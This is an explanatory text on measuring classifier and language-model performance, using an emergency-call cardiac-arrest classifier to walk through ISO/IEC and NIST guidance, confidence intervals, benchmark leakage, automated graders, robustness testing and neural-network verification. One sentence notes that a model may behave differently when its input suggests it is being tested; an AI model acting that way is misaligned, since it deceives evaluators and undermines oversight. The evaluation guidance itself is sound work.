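Precision depends on how common arrests are. If only 100 of every 10,000 calls were about an arrest, the same classifier would flag 85 arrests and 198 other calls, and its precision would drop to 30%. A supplier that adds extra arrests to its test set will report a higher precision than dispatchers will see.

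The main ISO document on these measures is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification for assessing classifiers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023) reproduces its 2022 text. TS 4213 uses "accuracy" to mean the share correct, so a supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97.74%. It also lists three other names for recall: true positive rate, sensitivity and hit rate. The centre can avoid misunderstandings by asking for the four counts in the table and calculating the other measures from them. TS 4213 advises against comparing models by share correct unless the classes are reasonably balanced, and these, at 1 to 49, are not.

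The F1 score combines precision and recall into a single figure, which is 60% here. It gives a missed arrest the same weight as a false alarm, though a dispatcher would consider a missed arrest worse. A variant, Fβ, lets the tester favour recall, and with β = 2 the result is 73%. The reader can't tell from either score how many arrests the classifier missed.

Another measure covers every cut-off at once. The tester plots recall against the false alarm rate for each possible cut-off and takes the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. TS 4213 calls this area a poor choice for imbalanced data. Good results at cut-offs that the centre would never use also increase the area.

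### An interval for recall

The centre and the supplier agreed that the lower end of a 95% interval for recall must reach 80%. A good choice for a proportion like recall is the Wilson interval. With p for the measured recall, n for the number of arrests and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.85 and n = 200, this is (0.8596 ± 0.0504) / 1.0192, or about 79.4% to 89.3%. The classifier narrowly fails.

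The interval contains every value of the true recall compatible with the result. If the true recall were 80%, the measured recall on 200 arrests would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.83 percentage points. Results up to 85.5%, which is 1.96 standard deviations above 80%, would be unremarkable. The classifier scored 85%, so the testers can't rule out a true recall of 80%, or slightly less.

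The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 80.05% to 89.95%, so the classifier passes. An agreement that specifies only "a 95% interval" therefore doesn't determine whether the classifier passes. Wilson's formula is better. If a classifier found 20 out of 20 arrests, the simple formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty despite the sample of only 20 patients, while Wilson's would give 84% to 100%. Language-model evaluations have the same problem. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Bowyer and colleagues, who showed that intervals based on the normal approximation fail on small benchmarks.

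With 200 arrests, the classifier needed to flag 172 to pass. At the same measured recall of 85%, about 250 arrests would have been enough, which means about 12,500 calls. But if a supplier plans a test with 250 arrests and the true recall is 85%, the measured recall will be lower about half the time, and the classifier will fail. For an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 470 arrests. Statisticians call this kind of planning a power analysis.

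The supplier should fix the size of a new test in advance and run it once, on fresh recordings. It shouldn't add calls to the failed test and recalculate after each batch until the classifier passes, because every recalculation is another chance to pass by luck.

The interval for the false alarm rate, by contrast, runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%, well below the limit of 3%. But both intervals assume that the calls are independent. If the 200 arrest recordings came from only 150 patients, because several bystanders rang about the same collapse, the uncertainty about recall would be larger than calculated.

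### Comparing two classifiers

Say a rival's classifier finds 160 of the same 200 arrests, a recall of 80%. TS 4213 requires testers to give both classifiers the same test data, which must not overlap with either one's training data. Developers may not use the test data to adjust settings, and nobody may change the hardware or system software during the assessment.

TS 4213 also restricts what testers may conclude from a difference in results. If only one supplier filtered out the line noise first, the filter may explain the difference. If the suppliers trained on different recordings, the difference must be attributed to the algorithm and the recordings together. This matters little to the centre, which buys the complete system, but a researcher who wants to know which algorithm is better has to control for both the filtering and the training recordings.

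TS 4213 describes several significance tests and leaves the choice open. The McNemar test suits two classifiers that have processed the same calls. It counts only the arrests that one classifier found and the other missed. Recall figures of 85% and 80% do not show how many such arrests there were. If the first classifier alone found 13 and the second alone found 3, two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The same recall figures could also come from a split of 35 to 25. Equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about 25% of the time, so the five-point gap could easily be luck.

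Comparing a classifier with many others makes a lucky result more likely, as does testing it in many districts. TS 4213 includes a correction for this. It names the correction after Bonferroni, but the steps it lists are those of Holm's refinement, which detects more of the real differences.

The 2022 edition of TS 4213 is still current. According to ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, a draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 4213, will replace it and extend it to regression, clustering and recommendation. ISO lists the draft as being at the enquiry stage. A page of the same title from ISS (2026) gives the draft's registration date as 29 May 2026, and DIN (2026) sells it as a draft of July 2026.

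### Two meanings of accuracy on a benchmark

The centre can test the classifier on a sample of its own calls. Developers of language models more often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose the supplier wants to add a language model that summarises each call for the dispatcher, and compares candidate models on a benchmark of 100 questions about call transcripts.

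*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is the share of the benchmark's questions that the model answers correctly. Generalized accuracy is the share it would answer correctly across all possible questions of the same kind.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same value but very different uncertainty. A model might always answer the same 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly and always fail the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, because another 100 questions might include more of the kind it fails. Narrowing that range requires new questions, since the model will get the same score on the old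 ones every time. The supplier needs the generalized figure because no real call will match the benchmark exactly.

Keller and colleagues propose estimating it with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the method has five steps:

1. The evaluator records every answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), together with the question and the language model.
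2. The evaluator assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the language model's ability a and the question's difficulty d, usually through the formula 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). A model with ability 1.5 then has an 82% chance on a question of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 38% chance on a hard one (d = 2).
3. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, so that the questions in the benchmark stand for a larger supply. Statisticians call these draws random effects, and the method is "mixed" because it combines them with fixed quantities.
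4. Software fits the abilities and the spread of the difficulties to all the answers at once. Every language model that attempts a question helps to show how hard it is, which is one reason why the method can give narrower intervals.
5. To get the generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages a language model's chance of success over the whole bell curve. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the model with ability 1.5 gets about 71.5% right overall, less than its 82% on an average question, because hard questions cost it more than easy ones gain.

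The same approach can account for factors other than the questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted such a model to 29,923 results from 54 language models on 9 benchmarks, with separate terms for the benchmark, the task and the software around the language model. One term measures how much better or worse a language model does on a particular benchmark than expected from its average. If that term is large, the choice of benchmark can change the ranking of the language models, and adding more tasks to the same benchmark won't remove this effect.

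### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report* summarizes the work and shows the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar scores for each model but different estimates of uncertainty. The usual calculation, which treats each question as one observation, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, but the mixed model's were narrower.

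Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, the supplier could truthfully report that one model did better on the benchmark, but would have no good reason to expect it to do better on new questions.

Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that correctly answers questions labelled "expert" will also answer those labelled easier.

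The method also separates variation in accuracy between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. They were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. The supplier could look for the kinds of table question the models tend to get wrong, but for the logic task it would first have to deal with answers that change from run to run.

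In another variance analysis, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributed only about 1% of the variance in results to repeat runs, far less than to question difficulty or to how particular systems perform on particular questions. That 1% probably understates the effect of chance, because about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and this would include changes in a system's answers to the same question between runs.

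Mixed models need more assumptions than a plain average does, though NIST notes that they also provide some ways to check those assumptions. The most important assumption, that the benchmark questions are a random sample of all similar questions, is hard to check with statistics because people who write the questions don't draw them at random from an actual population. Generalized accuracy is still the better target for the supplier, but it extends only to more questions of the same kind, so it applies to a dispatch centre's work only if the questions resemble that work.

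### The practices in NIST AI 800-2

NIST AI 800-2 covers the whole process of testing a language model on automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST released the document as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. No final version seems to have followed, since an international group of governments still linked to the draft when it published guidance based on the document in July.

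The draft has nine practices in three parts (The Box Commons, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, 2026). The table lists them in shortened form and applies them to the model that summarises calls.

| Practice | In the example |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define the objectives | Find out whether summaries correctly state if the patient is breathing |
| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Choose transcripts of emergency calls over medical exam questions |
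| 2.1 Design the protocol | Fix the instructions to the model, the number of runs and the scoring rules |
| 2.2 Write the code | Give each version of the test software a number |
| 2.3 Run the test and track results | Store each summary with the model version that produced it |
| 2.4 Debug the evaluation | Read the failed summaries and look for faults in the test |
| 3.1 Analyse the results | Report intervals as well as averages |
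| 3.2 Share details and data | Give the centre the individual summaries and their grades |
| 3.3 Make qualified claims | Limit the claim to calls like those in the test |

Practice 2.4 is easy to skip when the results look good. If the test software cut off every transcript after two minutes, all the candidate models would miss what callers said later, and the supplier might blame the models rather than the software.

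The Box Commons objects that the draft treats evaluation as a single event and does not explain when to repeat it. This gap matters for rented models because their providers can update them at any time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates on capability and should make reliability over repeated runs a separate objective.

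### Leaked test data

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the test method is biased, a larger sample gives a narrower interval around the wrong value.

The best-known bias arises when test data also appear in the training data. If 40 of the 200 test arrests involved incidents that were also in the training recordings, and the classifier flagged all 40, it found only 130 of the other 160, so its recall on new incidents would be about 81%, not 85%. TS 4213 gives a similar example of a model that separates native from non-native Spanish speakers. The model can learn to recognise individual voices, and will then do well on new clips of the same people. To prevent this, all of a speaker's clips should go in either the training set or the test set. The supplier should divide its recordings by incident in the same way.

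Developers of language models often can't tell whether the training text included a public benchmark. A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. If a model had access to the answers to 3% of the questions, its score could be up to 3 percentage points too high, which could be enough to rank the wrong model first.

Evaluators can also leak data to themselves by tuning instructions or settings on the questions that later produce the final score. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that builds on AI 800-2, describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance proposes using a handful of questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

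That split makes the final result less precise. A benchmark of 200 questions would leave about 50 for the final result, and a model that got 40 of them right would have an interval from 67% to 89%. The Network adds that the number of tuning questions usually matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with few questions should probably tune less and keep more for the final result.

### Wrong labels and unrepresentative samples

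When arrests are rare, a few wrong labels can greatly distort the measured recall. Suppose one in 200 of the 9,800 "other" calls was really an arrest that the doctors' records missed, and the classifier flagged none of them. There would then be 249 arrests, of which it found 170, so its recall would be 68% rather than 85%, even though 99.5% of the "no arrest" labels were right. TS 4213 recommends that testers report how they established the labels and how reliable those labels are. Where several doctors label the same calls, testers can also measure how closely the doctors agree.

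Wrong answer keys distort measurements of language models too. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. A model that was rightly confident it had solved a task could look overconfident because the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every model scored better at predicting its own failures, even though the models were the same.

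Even with perfect labels, a test sample can mislead if it leaves out some kinds of patient. Suppose the centre gets diagnoses only for patients who reached hospital, so the 200 test arrests exclude another 100 people who died at home. Some of the people who called about them may have found them late and described a body that was already cold. If the classifier would have flagged 60 of those 100, its recall on all arrests is 230/300, or 77%, compared with 170/200, or 85%, on the test sample. Testing on more calls from the same archive would not reveal this gap, because the centre would still have no diagnoses for people who died at home.

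### Averages that hide groups

An example in an annex to TS 4213, included to show the arithmetic, also shows how an average can mislead. A classifier sorts 4,964 items into three classes and gets 85.92% of them right, but its recall for the smallest class, which has 223 items, is only 29%. The largest class makes up 87% of the items, so it largely determines the overall figure. If each class counts equally, average recall is about 70%.

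The same can happen with groups of people. Suppose 20 of the 200 arrest calls came from callers with a Turkish accent, and the classifier flagged 12 of them. Its recall would be 60% for this group and 88% for everyone else, while the overall figure would still be 85%. With only 20 calls, the interval for the group is wide, from 39% to 78%, but it is entirely below 80%. That would be enough reason for the centre to ask for more recordings of such callers.

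Civil rights groups want NIST to require such breakdowns in important fields. The US National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations sent NIST the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) after a trial of the draft on language models that recommend houses to buyers. They argue that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure. If nobody plans to compare groups, even a well-executed test will miss discrimination. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the emergency calls, where testers can't calculate the figures for each group unless they record each caller's accent or someone listens to the calls again later.

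### Automated graders

Scoring a summary requires judging how good it is, whereas a flag is either right or wrong. Evaluators often use another language model as the grader because human graders are slow and expensive.

A score can depend more on which model grades a text than on the text itself. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that language models from seven providers gave to the same texts. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. The rest came from general differences between the providers' models and from the way each model scored particular texts. If the supplier changed graders between two tests, it could easily mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

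Grading errors can also make the difference between models look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of good summaries but also 30% of bad ones. A model that writes 80% good summaries will score 82%, and a model that writes 60% will score 69%. The measured gap is 13 points instead of 20, and the weaker model's score is inflated more.

Grading more summaries doesn't reduce error from the scoring method, because the same errors recur. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging over more questions or wordings reduces the error from choosing particular ones, but error from the scoring method shrinks only if the evaluator also varies the method.

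The Network advises evaluators to check automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Once the supplier in the example knows the two acceptance rates, it can also calculate the true score, (69 − 30)/(95 − 30) = 60%. People should also read some of the raw output. NFHA reports that manual audits in the housing trial found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

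### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to

A benchmark may measure the wrong thing even with clean data and perfect grading. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures an abstract ability such as reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to examine how benchmark creators deal with this problem. It warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading, calls for better practice and reporting, and provides a checklist.

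The Network similarly advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, explain why the tasks and measures fit that definition, and measure any component skills separately. The supplier might define its target as "states correctly whether the patient is breathing, when the caller has said so". A benchmark that scores summaries by how many words they share with a doctor's summary would fit this definition badly, because "the patient is breathing" and "the patient is not breathing" differ by only one word, so a fatal mistake would barely lower the score.

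Evaluators can also check validity from the results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two ideas from other fields to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity means tests of different abilities do not agree too closely. If a new benchmark for emergency summaries ranked ten models exactly as a spelling test does, the supplier should suspect that it measures general language skill. Discriminant validity is difficult to check in language models because larger models tend to be better at most things. Even valid tests of different abilities will therefore often agree.

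A model may also behave differently when something in the input suggests it is being tested. The Network warns that evaluators can't rule this out just because the model's output never mentions a test. Realistic inputs, which are desirable anyway, reduce this risk.

### AITE and hidden test data

NIST has started a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that deals with leakage by keeping the test data private. NIST (2026) published the programme's road map on 24 July 2026, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August as the start of testing. Data providers submit a task and a data set that others cannot access. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs in a closed environment. NIST then publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

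The programme is still small. It began with three tests and results from a single model, and is due to grow over four phases towards hundreds of tasks. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three, all of which combine text and images:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curation of human genome variants | 10,000 | Average error rate |
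| Recognition of public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The detection cost function used for public safety events would suit the dispatch centre. It adds up misses and false alarms, each with its own weight. If the centre counted a missed arrest as equal to 40 false alarms, the classifier's 30 misses and 196 false alarms would score 1,396, where lower is better. A system that never flags would score 8,000, and one that flags every call would score 9,800. The classifier does far better on this measure than the system that never flags, even though that system had the higher share correct. The result depends on the weight of 40, but everyone can see that number and dispute it.

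Keeping test data hidden protects against leakage but not against the other errors. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting results on AITE's tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. Secrecy also makes wrong labels harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect the answers. A developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps the best-scoring one will still benefit from luck, even without seeing the questions.

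*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. Such methods could help when a developer won't share its model and an evaluator won't share its questions.

The dispatch centre owns the recordings, so it has the simpler option of running the supplier's software on its own computers and returning only the counts. A doctor who works for neither side could check a sample of the labels, including some calls labelled "no arrest" that the classifier did not flag, since nobody would otherwise have a reason to review those.

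## Measuring robustness

The classifier's recall of 85% was measured on ordinary recordings from the centre's archive. The agreement with the supplier also limits how far recall may fall under background noise, so the testers have to measure it again under those conditions.

The example classifier is a neural network, a model built from layers of simple units that each combine numbers from the layer before. ISO/IEC (2021) divide the methods for assessing the robustness of such networks into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data sets, formal methods prove a mathematical property, and empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement. The draft standard 24029-3 covers the statistical methods in most detail. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026, but their catalogue still lists it as under development, so its wording could change.

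### Inside and outside the domain of use

Within the domain of use, the draft covers unusual words as well as noise. For example, a caller may say that her husband had a "Blackout", an English loanword in German that may be rare in the training recordings. Outside the domain, a test can cover one other form of German (such as Austrian German), several forms, or all of them.

Testers can run each recorded emergency call with and without noise, but to test the effect of dialect they need two separate sets of recordings, because no caller made the same call in both dialects.

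Suppose the classifier finds 75 of 100 arrests reported by Austrian callers, compared with 170 of 200 in the German set. Recall is 10 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 20 points. Even if the difference is real, dialect may not be the cause, because the Austrian recordings might come from a mobile network with heavier compression. ISO/IEC require the condition under test to be the main difference between the two sets, so the testers should match them on factors such as telephone type and the patient's age.

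If the classifier withholds its score on calls outside its domain, the testers should also measure how well it recognises those calls. If it withholds its score on 90 of 100 Polish calls, the other ten still get a score that means very little. If it also withholds its score on 3% of German calls, dispatchers get no help from it on 300 of every 10,000 German calls, some of which will be cardiac arrests.

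### The loss under noise

The testers add motorway noise to the 200 arrest recordings and run them again at the same cut-off:

| | Flag with noise | No flag with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag without noise | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| No flag without noise | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The classifier now misses 20 of the arrests it had found and finds 6 that it had missed, so recall falls from 85% to 78%. Those six calls had probably scored just below the cut-off, so a small random change was enough to raise them above it.

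With b for the arrests lost, c for those gained and n for all arrests, the 95% interval for the loss is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 7 ± 4.9 percentage points, or about 2 to 12. The agreed limit of 5 points is inside the interval, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier meets the limit.

The interval is much narrower because the testers used the same calls twice. If they had used 200 different arrests for the noisy test and got the same two recall figures, the interval would have run from just below zero to almost 15 points.

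The agreement doesn't specify who bears the remaining uncertainty. It requires the lower end of the interval for recall to reach 80%, but for noise it only sets a limit of 5 points. The supplier can argue that nobody has shown a breach, and the centre can argue that the measured loss is 7 points. The agreement should have required the upper end of the interval to stay within the limit, because the supplier would then have a reason to collect more arrests. If the measured loss stayed at 7 points, the testers would need about 1,200 arrests to show that the true loss exceeds 5 points. Adding six kinds of noise to the same 200 recordings would not replace the extra arrests, because the recordings would still come from only 200 patients.

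A limit on lost recall can also miss a large rise in false alarms. If noise raised every score, the classifier would find more arrests and pass the test, but it would also flag many more calls that did not involve an arrest. The testers should therefore add noise to the other 9,800 calls too and report the false alarm rate.

The draft's tests of combined perturbations matter because two perturbations together can reduce recall by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose noise alone lowers recall by 7 points and a weak signal alone lowers it by 4. Together they might lower it by 20. The classifier can still use the patient's gasps when words drop out, and the words when noise covers the gasps, but it can use neither when both problems occur at once.

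In the workflow from ISO/IEC's 2021 overview, testers return to an earlier step if a test misses its objective, and they may then add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. Like changing a threshold after the results are in, this is safe only if they also report the first result and run the revised test on new recordings.

### Other statistical measures

The draft lists five kinds of statistical measure, and only three of them come with a pass mark:

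| Measure | What the tester calculates | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Loss of recall, or of another metric, when conditions change | Against a limit set beforehand |
| Targeted test | Share of changed inputs to which the system responds wrongly | Against a limit set beforehand |
| Separability | Estimate of the smallest change that could alter the output | Only by comparing models |
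| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability that a random change breaks a requirement | Against a critical probability set beforehand |
| Curvature | How sharply the network's outputs bend as inputs vary | Only by comparing models |

A targeted test needs a rule for how the output should respond to a change. If the rule is that noise must not change the result, the classifier fails on 26 of the 200 arrests, or 13%. That is nearly twice the loss of recall, because the test also counts arrests that the classifier missed without noise but detected with it. ISO/IEC take their examples from CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software. A tester might swap neighbouring letters or add a random web address to a post, and check that the output stays the same. For a program that rates the mood of a text, a tester might add a cheerful phrase and check that the positive score doesn't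 drop.

These tests compare outputs with each other, so they work without labels. The centre could use calls from patients whose diagnosis it never learned. However, a classifier passes if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

Separability methods estimate how fast the score can change. If a score is 0.3 above the cut-off and can't change by more than 0.1 for each unit of change in the input, no change smaller than 3 units can remove the flag. The maximum rate is hard to find. The method in the draft samples many slopes around an input and estimates the steepest one with extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century. The samples may have missed a steeper slope, which is a good reason to use the method only for comparing models.

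Statistical reliability engineering is useful when failures are rare. If one random noise in a million lowers the score below the cut-off and removes a flag, a tester who tries noises one by one would typically need about a million attempts to see one failure. In multi-level splitting, the tester keeps the 10% of noises that lower the score most, makes variations of them, and repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach the cut-off, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after perhaps a few thousand attempts. This estimate depends on which noises the tester considers likely, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who can choose an unlikely one.

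Under the same heading, the draft suggests measuring the uncertainty of a network's outputs, for example with Shannon entropy. For a yes-or-no output, a probability of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and 99% has about 0.08. The draft treats low entropy as a sign of robustness, which is doubtful. A classifier that gives a 99% probability of no arrest on every call about an infant has low entropy but misses every arrest in those calls. The draft also suggests Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary. This has the same weakness, because a network can give the same wrong answer on every run.

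Curvature analysis assumes that real inputs fill only a thin, smooth surface within the space of all possible inputs. For example, most random strings of numbers sound like hiss when played as audio, and only a tiny share sound like a person on the telephone. The network maps that surface to a surface of outputs, and in the draft, a flatter output surface counts as more robust. Flatness doesn't show that a classifier is useful, since one that gives every call the same score has a perfectly flat output surface.

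### What a proof covers

Formal methods try to replace sampling with proof. ISO/IEC (2023) describe three steps: engineers describe the network mathematically, state a requirement, and run a program that checks it. The program returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The standard covers four properties:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. For example, the flag remains for every change to a recording up to a given size.
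- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes, and has nothing to do with recall. An engineer might require that the score never moves by more than 0.05.
- Relevance is the ranking of inputs by their effect on the output. The patient's gasps should matter more than a hum on the line. People have to judge whether a ranking makes sense, so two reviewers may disagree.
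- Reachability concerns software that acts, and is about whether it can get into certain states. The classifier takes no actions, but an agent that dispatched ambulances might leave a district with none.

Many checking programs calculate the range of values that each unit can take. For example, if a score is 2a − 3b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, the score must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. If the cut-off is 0.1, this proves that the flag stays, without anyone having to test changed recordings.

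The calculated ranges are often too wide. For example, if two units both copy the same input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. A program that uses only the two ranges gets −1 to 1, because it doesn't account for both values coming from x. If it splits the range of x into halves and calculates each separately, it gets −0.5 to 0.5. More splitting narrows the result further, but each round can double the work, which is a large part of why proofs take so long.

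Most proofs are local, meaning they hold only for changes to one particular input. Global proofs cover all valid inputs, but engineers have to define those inputs first. This is feasible for a program that warns pilots of collisions, since its few inputs describe things like distance and speed. It is much harder for sound, where a single number in the recording means nothing by itself.

A stability proof also doesn't show that the output is correct. If the classifier misses an arrest, the proof guarantees that it will also miss it in every slightly different version of the input. The proof covers only the network, so the software around it can still fail to show the flag.

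### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing is a way to get a guarantee for networks that are too large for such calculations. The software adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this majority vote can withstand. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. For two possible answers, the argument goes as follows:

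1. Let p be the probability that the original classifier flags a noisy copy of a recording, where the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An attacker now changes the recording, which shifts the centre of all the noisy copies by the same amount.
2. Nothing is known about where the classifier's errors lie, except that they make up at most a share 1 − p of the copies. The proof therefore places them where the shift helps the attacker most. Compared with the old copies, the shifted ones become steadily more common in the direction of the change. The worst possible errors thus fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to that direction.
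3. A share p of the original copies lies on the safe side of the boundary, so its distance from the original recording is σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies.
4. The attacker's change moves the centre towards the boundary. More than half of the copies still get a flag until the centre reaches it, so the vote can't change if the attacker's change is smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

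With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius R is 1.16.

A radius of 1.16 covers only a small region. Ten seconds of telephone sound consist of about 80,000 numbers, which we can take to lie between −1 and 1. A change of size 1.16 could alter all of them by about 0.004, which is a faint hiss. Motorway noise that altered them by 0.1 would have a size of about 28. The example is also generous, because random noise with σ = 0.5 would drown out the caller, and a real classifier would be unlikely to reach p = 0.99. A smaller σ would leave the speech audible but shrink the radius in proportion.

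Raising p doesn't help much either, because testers can only estimate it by sampling. If all 1,000 noisy copies in a sample get a flag, testers can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 1.37. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, so a better proof wouldn't increase it.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise also certifies only a round region, which extends equally far in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on regions of other shapes and a series of negative results about smoothing. An Austrian accent would fall outside all of these small regions, because it changes most of the numbers in a recording even though a listener barely notices it. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so the centre would have to run the classifier many times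 on every call.

### How far verification scales

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how well programs can verify neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven teams. The winning program in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates ranges and splits them, much as in the example above but with tighter bounds and on a graphics processor. It got these results on six of the sets:

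| Task | Parameters in the network | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying reworded sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
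| Images, VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases on the largest network but left 77 undecided on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply values that all depend on the input, which makes tight ranges hard to calculate. The cases for the largest network also include changes to a single pixel, which leave most of the network's values almost unchanged.

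The transformers in the competition were unusually small, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Current language models have many billions of parameters. The results therefore fit NIST's view that formal verification of large models is generally not achievable, although the 138-million-parameter result shows that size alone doesn't rule out verification.

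More time would solve some of the undecided cases, but not all. The organisers describe a separate experiment with 60,000 verification tasks on six image networks and a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. About 5% of the tasks ran out of time, and for one network 14% did.

Verification programs have bugs too. In the 2026 report, 94 results from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winning program had one such result, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of it.

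Wrong proofs are especially hard to catch. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than the winner. But the set's designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

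### Average and worst cases

A test with random noise estimates how often the classifier fails. Suppose 3 of 1,000 random noises remove a flag. An ordinary caller would have a 0.3% chance of encountering one, but an attacker who can search for one of the three will succeed every time. Adversarial testing therefore looks for the worst change within a fixed limit. It is the relevant test for Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which covers inputs designed to cause a mistake.

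A common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly makes the small change to an input that would lower the system's score most, while keeping the total change within a set limit. ISO/IEC suggest reporting the share of inputs that the system gets wrong after such an attack.

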